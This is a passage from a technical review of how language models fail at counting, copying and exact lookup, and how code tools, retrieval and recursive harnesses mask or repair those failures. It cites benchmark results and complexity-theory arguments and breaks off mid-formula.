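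A test of this account used three models and long tasks in which every step has its own label. The tasks were following a chain of links from word to word, adding up a list of changes, and tracking the state of a simple machine. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of about 300 links, more than three times its counting capacity, and was still adding up changes correctly at the test's limit of 320. The evidence from Gemini 3.7 Flash is weaker. It failed at 276 steps on one labelled task, below its counting capacity of 352, and the limit of 320 was too low to show whether it could exceed that capacity on the others.

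A test in which objects swap places supports the same conclusion. The model reads a written history of the swaps and has to say where an object ended up. Turning on reasoning lengthened the history that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, but raised counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. Most of the capacities with reasoning are uncertain or only lower bounds, so the size of the gain is approximate.

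The models' written reasoning shows how counting goes wrong. Dai and Fan classified 697 traces that ended in a wrong count, with some help from a language model. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model counted its own written copy of the list, which differed from the original, continued past its end or stopped at a round number. In one trace, the model went on to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual list. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so the traces are not a complete record of how a model got its answer.

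### A count that doesn't reach the answer

As with addition, a model that gives a wrong answer may still encode a good estimate of the right one. Dai and Fan examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe on the early layers, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, gave the exact count between 69% and 96% of the time. A probe on the last layer did worse. Beyond the counting limit, the estimate from the early layers still rose with the length of the list, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

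A probe can find information that the network doesn't use for its answer, so the researchers also changed the internal values. They copied the values at the last eight to twelve items of one list into a list of a different length, then added more items. The count continued exactly from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 cases in gpt-oss-20b, and in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases in two larger models. These values therefore carry the running total, at least in part. Changing only the quantity that the probe reads, at the point where the model answers, had almost no effect.

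Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced counting errors in small models to particular components. Asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, and the 3B version always answered 14. Probes could recover the count from nearly every layer, but about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, a component that transforms each position separately overwrote this signal with the wrong number. Switching this component off changed the wrong answer. When commas replaced the spaces, the 3B model answered 10, but the 1B model still answered 8.

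If every item in this test is the same, the count rises in step with the length of the prompt, so a probe could be detecting the length instead. Dai and Fan separated the two by scattering the target items among others. They found different signals for the count and the length, but a probe recovered the exact count in only 19% to 29% of trials and came within one of it in 43% to 86%. The networks hold a good estimate of the count in these mixed lists, but the evidence that they hold an exact count is weaker.

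Models also differ in how they miscount. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 different items. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, because it tends to replace an odd count with a nearby even one. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it nearly always counted too few, and OLMo 2 32B often answered with one of a few middle-sized numbers.

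The number of tokens per item can't explain these results. Lists of random character strings took about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, yet every model counted the strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may be why.

As in the other studies, a probe could usually recover the right count when the model's answer was wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct such errors by rescaling the output of a late component. This corrected 20% to 25% of the selected errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake. A repair found in one model may therefore do little in another. When they applied the change to all of the larger Qwen model's answers, it corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 right answers wrong.

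Short lists are now less of a problem. According to *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters counted lists of up to 20 items with no or almost no errors, and a 4-billion-parameter version was right 96% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter model still had a counting capacity of only 35 in Dai and Fan's test, a limit that lists of 20 items are too short to reveal.

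### Passing a list to a program

Code makes counting exact when the items are in a file. The model writes a short program that opens the file and counts the lines, and the items never pass through the neural network. The model needs to know only the file's name and layout, so counting a million rows is no harder for it than counting ten.

When a list exists only in the prompt, the model must retype all of it in the tool call, because the program has no access to the conversation. The model does the same with the digits of a long sum.

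Dai and Fan tested this step separately. They gave two models the rows of identical items and required them to copy each row exactly into a tool that records a sequence, without asking for a count. The models' capacities, 352 and 89, match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. One model copied correctly up to 420 items, then left out blocks and came out 50 to 200 items short. The other copied correctly up to 448 items, then repeated material and ran up to 475 items too long.

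A program that counted these copies would have returned the right number up to those limits. Code would therefore have extended the range of Gemini 3.7 Flash by about a fifth and that of Claude Sonnet 5 fivefold. Beyond those limits the copies were wrong, so the program's count would have been wrong too.

Claude Sonnet 5's result also raises a question about the claim that written working can't help, because a model that copies 448 items without error could in principle number each one as it goes and report the last number. In the reasoning traces, models try this, but their numbered copies stop matching the original. The added numbers may make the copy look less like the source and so harder to keep aligned with it, but the study doesn't test this.

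Copying also fails when the items differ. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models, all from 2025 or earlier, to copy 28-digit decimal numbers from the prompt into a Python program. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the programs contained every one exactly. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 programs did. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the program contained none of the required numbers.

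A small, constant error rate can't explain this drop. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied 100 numbers perfectly in all of its roughly 200 runs, or about 20,000 numbers in total. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate that fits this record, at least 95% of its runs with 300 numbers should also have been perfect. Instead none were, and the average run included 74% of the numbers. A cap on output length may explain part of the shortfall, since the best runs with 500 numbers stopped at about 260 to 270, but Haque and colleagues didn't have the output lengths needed to check. The models they tested are also weaker than today's best, so the result shows that copying distinct items can fail abruptly, but not at what length current systems would fail.

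The harness can avoid the copying by storing the list in a file and letting the model pass the program the file name. Haque and colleagues likewise recommend leaving exact copying and checking to ordinary software. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports that production harnesses now save long tool results to files and give the model a pointer or a short preview. A list that a user pastes into a chat needs the same treatment, because otherwise a system that counts a spreadsheet's rows correctly may miscount the same rows in a message.

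### Counting and the length of tasks

Few people need a machine to count identical letters, but Dai and Fan chose the task as the simplest example of work in which every step changes a result that the text doesn't record. They suggest that long projects also depend on the ability to keep track of such a result, for instance when a researcher draws a conclusion from many earlier experiments, including the failed ones.

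Dai and Fan's main evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The rank correlation was 0.83 across the 24 models with all the necessary scores. Better models tend to be better at everything, so Dai and Fan controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, which left a partial correlation of 0.74. Under the same control, the correlations between counting and two other benchmarks, which had been strong, dropped to 0.07 and 0.30.

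The relationship came from a screen of 66 benchmarks, and a search that wide can turn up strong correlations by chance. The result survived a statistical correction for the number of benchmarks, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is wide, from 0.39 to 0.87. The general index alone predicted 81% of the variation in time horizon. Adding counting capacity raised this to 90%, but the interval for that gain includes zero, so counting capacity may add nothing to a forecast that already uses general ability.

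Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from about 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600, so something other than counting drove the improvement. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would be a better test, because their general ability is higher and their counting capacity much lower, but METR's leaderboard had no scores for them when Dai and Fan made the comparison.

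A correlation also can't show that a short counting range makes long tasks fail. METR's agents can keep notes and run code, so it is unclear why a limit measured without tools should affect them. Dai and Fan suggest that an agent has to reread its notes and combine them in one step, which would limit how many notes it can use. They could test this by varying the length of the notes, but they haven't done so.

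The closest thing to an experiment has a model count while doing a second task. If both tasks draw on the same capacity, the model should not be able to count as far. Following a chain of links cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value in five repeated scans. Applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, but a harmless task of the same length cut it to 91%, and five scans were too few to tell the two effects apart. Other second tasks had no clear effect. Even Claude Sonnet 5's drop could come from ordinary interference between two tasks rather than a shared capacity.

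## Exact lookup with and without retrieval

Exact recall is also a weak point of the network alone, though it should be easier than counting because usually only one item matters rather than the whole list. The item may be stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, as a boxer's career record might be. Or it may be only in the context, like an invoice number in a contract the user has just pasted. The network can fail at both kinds of lookup, for different reasons.

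### Facts stored in the weights

Language models learn facts as a by-product of predicting text. For each passage, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next tokens more likely. Each page that repeats a fact moves the weights in roughly the same direction, so a fact on three pages gets far less reinforcement than one on thousands, and the same weights have to store everything else too. When a user asks for the rare fact, the model still gives every token a probability, so it can produce a name or date of the right kind even when the correct one is barely more likely than the alternatives.

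*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 lookup questions, such as the boiling point of triphosgene or who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Annotators confirmed that Wikipedia contains every answer, so the facts were very probably in the models' training data. The Google team favoured less popular topics and kept only questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use.

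In a second test, the models had a search engine and were asked 1,884 different questions. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly, declined to answer or got wrong in each test. The percentage wrong is 100 minus the other two, so it may include a few answers that the automatic grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: declined | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: declined | Search: wrong |
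|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. From memory, GPT-5 mini gave far fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but also fewer wrong ones, because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions.

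These models date from 2025, but rare facts are still hard for the newest ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for false ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In the company's latest results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

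### The same facts with a search engine

Search puts a fact in the model's context, so the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it from its weights. In the FACTS search test, every model used the same search engine and averaged between three and five searches per question.

Search helps most when a question chains several facts together. For example, one question asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified by its database number. The model must identify the drug before it can give the month. If a model recalled each of two facts 70% of the time, independently, it would recall both 49% of the time.

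The two halves of the table use different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the benefit of search. A rough comparison is possible because Cheng and colleagues, when building the search test, removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. With search, the same model got 60.0% of the remaining questions right and 18.5% wrong. This exaggerates the gain, since the model probably missed some of those questions through bad luck and would get them right on a second attempt without search. Search doesn't always bring a large gain. On one group of two-step questions, Gemini models available when the team wrote the questions scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

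In August 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's error rates without and with browsing in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies, GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. The worst of the seven models tested without browsing had a rate of 37.7%, and the worst of the five tested with browsing had a rate of 5.7%. On questions about general concepts, GPT-5's rate fell only from 1.1% to 0.7% with browsing. This fits the explanation that models recall facts less reliably when fewer training texts contain them, because details of a particular person's life appear in fewer texts than general concepts do.

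Models make more errors in everyday use than on these tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5 with reasoning were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, an older reasoning model, the rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's answers contained 7.2 correct claims on average, so if its errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would include at least one wrong claim, major or minor. OpenAI also warns in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per answer.

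OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. It doesn't separate results with browsing from results without it, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better recall.

Search also depends on the model's memory, because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programming question about MCP, where a model without the relevant knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol". *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The task was to name the two-word type of model that customer-retention studies by the researchers Kashyap and Fader had in common. Without reasoning,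 the system ran a generic search and incorrectly answered "discrete time". With reasoning, the model first recalled what Fader is known for, wrote a more specific query and found the right answer, "beta geometric".

### Finding an item in a long text

When the item is already in the context, the network has to find it with attention. Attention doesn't compare characters. It gives each earlier position a score for how well it matches what the current position needs, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the information from all positions in those proportions. Suppose that the right position has score $s$ and each of $n$ other positions has the lower score $d$. The right position then gets the weight

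$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n\,e^{d}} = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-(s-d)}} .$$

If the right position scores 10 higher than every other position, it gets about 96% of the attention weight among 1,000 others but only 18% among 100,000. Similar items, such as thousands of invoice numbers that differ in one digit, narrow the gap and reduce that weight further. A real network has many attention mechanisms in many layers and can sharpen its choice, so this single-step calculation overstates the problem, but it shows why lookup gets harder with longer inputs and more similar items.

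A text-matching command avoids the problem by comparing characters. The model can write `grep -n "INV-20417" ledger.txt`, and the program prints every line containing that exact string, with its line number. A database query such as `SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = 'INV-20417'` does the same for a table. Both work however long the file or table is, but they match only the exact characters. If a document spells the number "INV 20417", they find nothing, whereas a model reading the text might well recognise it.

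Models used to have trouble finding one distinctive phrase in a long text, but this problem is now mostly fixed. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) notes that the strongest models reliably find such a phrase in more than a million tokens of unrelated text. The same models struggle with far shorter texts when the answer depends on almost every line.

### Recursive language models

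Zhang and colleagues at MIT propose a harness that keeps a long text out of the model's context. The harness stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model, called the root, receives only a short description of the variable, including its length and first few characters. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, search it for patterns or cut it into pieces. The harness runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of the printed output.

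The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text. This is the recursive step, and a short loop can launch hundreds of these calls. Suppose the text contains 3,000 questions and the user wants to know how many are about a place. The root model can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a second model for labelling, stores the labels in a list and counts them in Python, so neither model has to keep the total. The root model keeps writing code and reading its output until it puts an answer in a variable named `Final`, which the harness returns to the user.

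An ordinary agent harness puts the prompt in the model's context and, when the context is full, has a model summarise it, which loses detail. If the harness also lets the model call a second one, the first model must write out each request separately, so it can delegate only a few.

The main experiments used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The BrowseComp-Plus test has 150 questions that each require combining information from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG has 50 tasks that require labeling nearly every line of a text and combining the labels. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks that require comparing nearly every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100, and the average cost per task in dollars where Zhang and colleagues report it.

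| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (text too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Agent that summarises | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive harness, no calls to a second model | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
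| Recursive harness, one level of calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive harness, three levels of calls | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For lookup, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus with the documents in its prompt and 94.0 with them in a file, slightly better than the recursive harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, went from 0 to 84.0 with the same change. Recursive calls matter more when a model has to interpret every line. Without them, the recursive harness scored below GPT-5 alone on OOLONG.

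Some of the differences are uncertain. On OOLONG, the 12-point gap between GPT-5 alone and the recursive harness with one level of calls is about six tasks out of 50. The paper reports that the recursive harness beats Claude Code by a median of 13%, but the harness ran GPT-5 and Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.1, so the figure mixes the effects of the harness and the model. Costs also vary widely. On BrowseComp-Plus, the harness with one level of calls cost an average of $0.99 per question, with a standard deviation of $1.22, against an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents. In general, a typical run of the harness cost less than a run of the model alone, but a few very long runs made the harness more expensive on average.

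The harness also needs a model that writes good code. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, one level of recursive calls raised the OOLONG score from 36.0 to 48.0, but two levels lowered it to 26.0. The model often made syntax errors, and deeper recursion passed them on to more calls. Unless its instructions warned against it, the model launched thousands of calls for simple tasks. Even a stronger model can do worse on some tasks in this harness. On a test of long reasoning, GPT-5.2 improved from 38.7% to 50.6% overall but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on the mathematics questions. Adding hints on how to split up the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%.

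### Questions that retrieval cannot answer

A search returns the passages that best match a query, so it doesn't help when the answer is spread over the whole text. Because nearly every line matters in the OOLONG tasks, no phrase marks the relevant ones. The agent with keyword search scored 38.0, while GPT-5 scored 44.0 by reading everything. Even the recursive harness, which reads every part of the text, scored at most 58.0.

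Retrieval also fails if the source doesn't contain the fact or the query doesn't reach it. Żywot and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B without tools to a system in which the same model could delegate web searches. One question asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, the model wrongly placed the performer in London and answered "Tower of London". With tools, the first three searches returned nothing useful. A better query then identified the band Danko Jones, from Toronto, and a further search found Casa Loma. On another question, about obscure history, every search returned nothing and the system gave no answer, although the model without tools answered correctly from memory.

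A wrong search result can also displace a correct memory. In one case from Żywot and colleagues, the model had memorized the correct value of an identifier, but a web search returned a different one. A second agent put the wrong value into a program, which then calculated the wrong final answer. The program ran correctly, and nobody had tampered with the search results. In both of these failures, the tool's output, or the lack of it, overrode what the model had memorized.

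These cases are frequent enough to lower scores on GPQA, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Without reasoning, direct access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44.9% to 39.9%, or ten fewer correct answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 53.5% to 47.0%. With reasoning, the drops were smaller, from 50.0% to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 60.1% for the larger one. Any one of these differences could be chance, but all four are drops. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts as the castle question does, the same tools raised the smaller model's accuracy from 4.0% to 10.5%.

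A simple calculation shows why the same tools can help on one test and hurt on another. Let $m$ be the share of questions that the model gets right from memory, $f$ the share of its wrong answers that tools fix, and $b$ the share of its right answers that they spoil. Its accuracy with tools is then

$$m(1-b) + (1-m)f ,$$

and tools help only if $m$ is below $f/(f+b)$. If tools fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 10% of right ones, they help a model that knows less than 75% of the answers and hurt one that knows more. On GPQA, tools must have spoiled at least 11% of the smaller model's correct answers, because that is the share needed to explain the drop even if they fixed none of the wrong ones (ignoring random variation between runs).

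Qwen3-8B did much better on GPQA, at 58.6%, when the system planned with reasoning before delegating any work. It made 5 tool calls on the whole test, compared with 72 without the planning, and removing web search lowered the score only to 57.1%. The gain therefore came mostly from the reasoning and the way the system stored its intermediate results, and very little came from search. Żywot and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models from 2025, and tools lowered the larger model's score more than the smaller one's when neither used reasoning. Their results don't show how often today's strongest models replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong search result.

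## Masked or repaired, and how to tell

A system with a search engine can correctly answer a question that its network would still get wrong without search. It would get the same score if the network had learned the fact. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs an exact definition of a masked failure and a way to check for one.

### What makes a failure masked

Anyone who calls a failure masked has to specify a set of cases, a configuration in which the network alone fails on them, a configuration with the same weights in which the system succeeds, and the conditions that success depends on. For 12-digit products, a code interpreter must be available, the model must call it, and the digits must pass to and from the program unchanged.

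Hardly any model is always right or always wrong, so "fails" needs a threshold. Let $e_{\text{net}}$ be the error rate of the network alone on the chosen cases, $e_{\text{sys}}$ the error rate of the system, and $\varepsilon$ the highest error rate that the user will accept. The failure is masked if

$$e_{\text{sys}} \le \varepsilon < e_{\text{net}}$$

and repaired if an earlier network missed the threshold and $e_{\text{net}} \le \varepsilon$ now holds. GPT-5 with reasoning got 97.8% of long products right, so its failure is repaired for a user who accepts 5% errors but not for one who accepts 1%.

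A tool can also move a failure to another step. If Claude Sonnet 5 copied a list of identical items into a program that counted them, the program would mask the model's counting failure only on lists short enough for the model to copy without a mistake. On longer lists, the model would fail at copying instead.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class counting and basic arithmetic as fundamental failures, meaning that they come from how the models are built and affect many tasks. They distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. A masked failure combines the two, because the network performs poorly while the system looks reliable until a condition changes. They also note that reliance on tools increasingly overshadows research into the models' own arithmetic. If so, fewer people will measure what networks can do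 without tools.

### Running the same cases again

The test is to run the same cases with and without the tool, keeping the model, reasoning setting and token limit the same, and then to give the network larger cases without the tool.

| With the tool | Without the tool | Larger cases without the tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | not needed | masked |
| right | right | right | repaired over the range tested |
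| right | right | wrong | repaired up to a limit |
| wrong | wrong | not needed | still visible, or moved to another step |
| wrong | right | not needed | the tool spoils the answer |

When the system gives a wrong answer even with the tool, the tester has to read the log. If the program received the right numbers and returned the right result, the error came after the program ran.

Switching off a tool can cause new failures. If the harness's instructions still mention the interpreter, the model may write a call that nothing executes, so the tester should remove the tool's description as well. Without the tool, a model may also need to write far more text and reach its token limit, so the tester should record unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. If the harness also retries failed answers or checks them, the tester has to switch off these functions one at a time to find out which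 one hides the failure.

The number of cases limits what a perfect score can prove. If a model gets all of $n$ independent cases right, its true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Twenty correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake.

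### Four hard cases

Some models multiply correctly when they reason first but not when they answer directly. The network does all the computing itself, without a tool, so the failure is repaired, but only when the model reasons first. The failure returns if someone lowers the reasoning setting or the token limit.

A failure can return when the written working is cut slightly short. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained a three-layer network to evaluate expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. For (7 + 9) × 3, the working is 5 × 3 and then 4. Different versions of the network wrote the working up to a different step, then gave the answer. Those that wrote only a few steps did far worse than the same network inside a harness that checked each step. Accuracy jumped between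 18 and 19 written steps, and at 19 and 20 the network matched the harness. The harness had an advantage, because its checker compared each proposed step with the correct working.

Another model may be right on numbers of up to nine digits but untested on ten. Its failure is repaired up to nine digits, and its status beyond that is unknown. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show why extrapolating is risky in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers to track the arrangement of five objects after each shuffle in a series, and recorded the longest series on which accuracy stayed at 95% or more. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 additional layers. Networks of a given depth were therefore reliable only up to some length, and shorter tests would not have revealed the limit.

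With a hosted model, a tester can switch off every visible tool and still not know whether the company's servers run code, so they can't be sure whether a failure has been masked or repaired. Errors give some evidence. A program wouldn't add two numbers with one of them shifted by a whole token, so that error suggests that the network did the sum. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers on very long sums also suggest this, although a miscopied tool result could look similar. A perfect score gives no such evidence. With an open-weight model, the tester can rule out hidden tools by running it on a computer where it has no access to other software.

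Most people can multiply two 12-digit numbers with pencil and paper but not in their heads. By the definition above, their failure is masked, and the condition is that they have paper. We would still say that they can multiply, because the label describes what their success depends on, not how skilled they are. Paper only stores the digits while the person carries out every step, whereas a calculator carries out the steps itself. A model's written working is like paper, which is a good reason to count it as part of the network alone and to count a code interpreter as a tool. Mohsenvand's squared-paper system falls in between, since its software laid out the page but the small model did all the arithmetic.

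### Training a student on the harness's runs

Developers could try to repair a masked failure by training the network on the harness's successful runs. Gai and colleagues tested this with a teacher consisting of a base model inside a harness. Each teacher run leaves a trace, which records what the model proposed and what the harness did with it. They then trained a student to write such traces without a harness. If the student matches the teacher, the network has learned what the harness added.

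In the controlled experiments, the base model and the student were the same tiny network, with two layers and 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types in which every opening bracket has its proper partner, as in ([]{}). Here the harness could take back a bad choice. At each step, it estimated the probability $V$ that the model would go on to complete a valid string, both before and after the proposed bracket, and backtracked with probability

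$$p = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is a small fixed minimum. If a bracket lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, the harness backtracked 75% of the time.

The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, played here on five-by-five grids with at most three walls. Gai and colleagues used both the backtracking harness and A*, a classic search method. A* keeps a list of board positions and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated distance remaining. In this version, the search tried only the two moves that the model rated most likely from each position. This teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions.

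Students trained only on traces did worse than the base model, which had never been trained with a harness. Students that started from the base model and trained on a mix of traces and ordinary solutions performed about as well as the base model and well below the teacher. Gai and colleagues varied the share of ordinary solutions, the length of training, the format of the traces and the puzzles they came from. Using twenty times as many traces barely changed the result.

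Larger students did better. With the backtracking harness on Sokoban, the largest students overtook the teacher. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 to 13 percentage points with larger students, but no student caught up. The paper's introduction, however, gives the impression that large enough students always catch up.

The student learned a simpler harness more easily, but only for strings with the usual mix of bracket types. In this harness, a verifier flagged bracket mistakes, and the harness deleted the last four brackets and let the model try again. On the usual mix, the student got about 97% right, against 95% for the base model and 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. When the mix was reversed, the best student got 68%, only slightly above the base model's 65% and far below the same teacher's 87%.

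### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then moved to a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and a harness called Branching, which arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom writes a solution to the problem, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one. A tree with four branches at each of three levels needs 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

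The base model solved about 31% of 500 test problems with one call, and the 85-call harness solved 43.6%. A student of the same size, which had to write the whole trace in one go, levelled off near 36%, recovering about two fifths of the gain. The remaining gap of about 38 problems is more than chance alone would usually produce. The student recovered most of the gain from small trees, but only the harness kept improving as the trees grew.

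Training a larger share of the student's weights added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the teacher, but a larger model usually solves more problems to begin with, so its score alone doesn't show that it learned to do the harness's work itself.

Some traces are also too long to train on. Gai and colleagues ran Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built for olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results. A 40-call tree did, but its traces were about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window.

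### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

To explain the gap, Gai and colleagues prove a theorem about reachability, the problem of deciding whether following one-way arrows between points can lead from a point $s$ to a point $t$.

In the theorem, the harness only asks the model whether there is an arrow from $u$ to $v$, which the model answers by looking up one entry in a table. The harness does the rest with a simple loop. It starts at $s$, marks every point one arrow away as visited, and repeats from the newly marked points until it finds no more. Then it checks whether $t$ is marked. For $N$ points, this takes at most $N^2$ questions and a little over $3N$ bits of notes. With 1,000 points, that is at most a million questions and about 3,000 bits.

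By itself, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their size can grow no faster than a fixed power of its length. Reachability belongs to a class called NL, the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it can guess and only one sequence of guesses has to succeed. A very simple conversion turns any problem in NL into a reachability question, so if TC⁰ circuits could decide reachability, they could solve every problem in NL.

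The theorem assumes that they can't, meaning that NL is not contained in TC⁰. Nobody has proved this, but complexity theorists widely believe it. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a common conjecture is that TC⁰ circuits can't even decide whether two points are connected when every link runs both ways. That stronger conjecture would imply Gai and colleagues' assumption.

The theorem also covers a student that writes a little working before it answers, as long as the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For example, if the input has a million symbols and the student writes 20 tokens, each with two possible values, there are only about a million possible texts, and a circuit can check them all in parallel with two additional layers. With 1,000 tokens there would be $2^{1000}$ texts, and the argument no longer works.

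### Large models that reason at length

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the theorem does not apply to them. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that an idealised network can decide reachability if the number of steps it writes grows with the square of the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the network can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in similarly bounded time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that such networks can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited.

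The written reasoning is also not necessarily impractically long. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li and Svete, 2026) shows that written reasoning can run standard algorithms with only a modest increase in the number of steps. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) constructs two-layer networks that write out a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up to try the next. In a tree, exactly one path joins any two points, so a tree with 1,000 points has 999 links. The search goes along each link once in each direction, which takes 1,998 moves.

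These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as happened with four-digit multiplication in Bai and colleagues' small networks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search from carefully chosen examples of written searches and apply it to new graphs. The result covers one simplified network and one kind of training data, but it shows that a network can learn a search loop when it has room to write the steps.

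The theorem also concerns graphs of every size and leaves open what a network can do at a given size. A construction by Merrill and Sabharwal decides reachability with $d$ layers on graphs of up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

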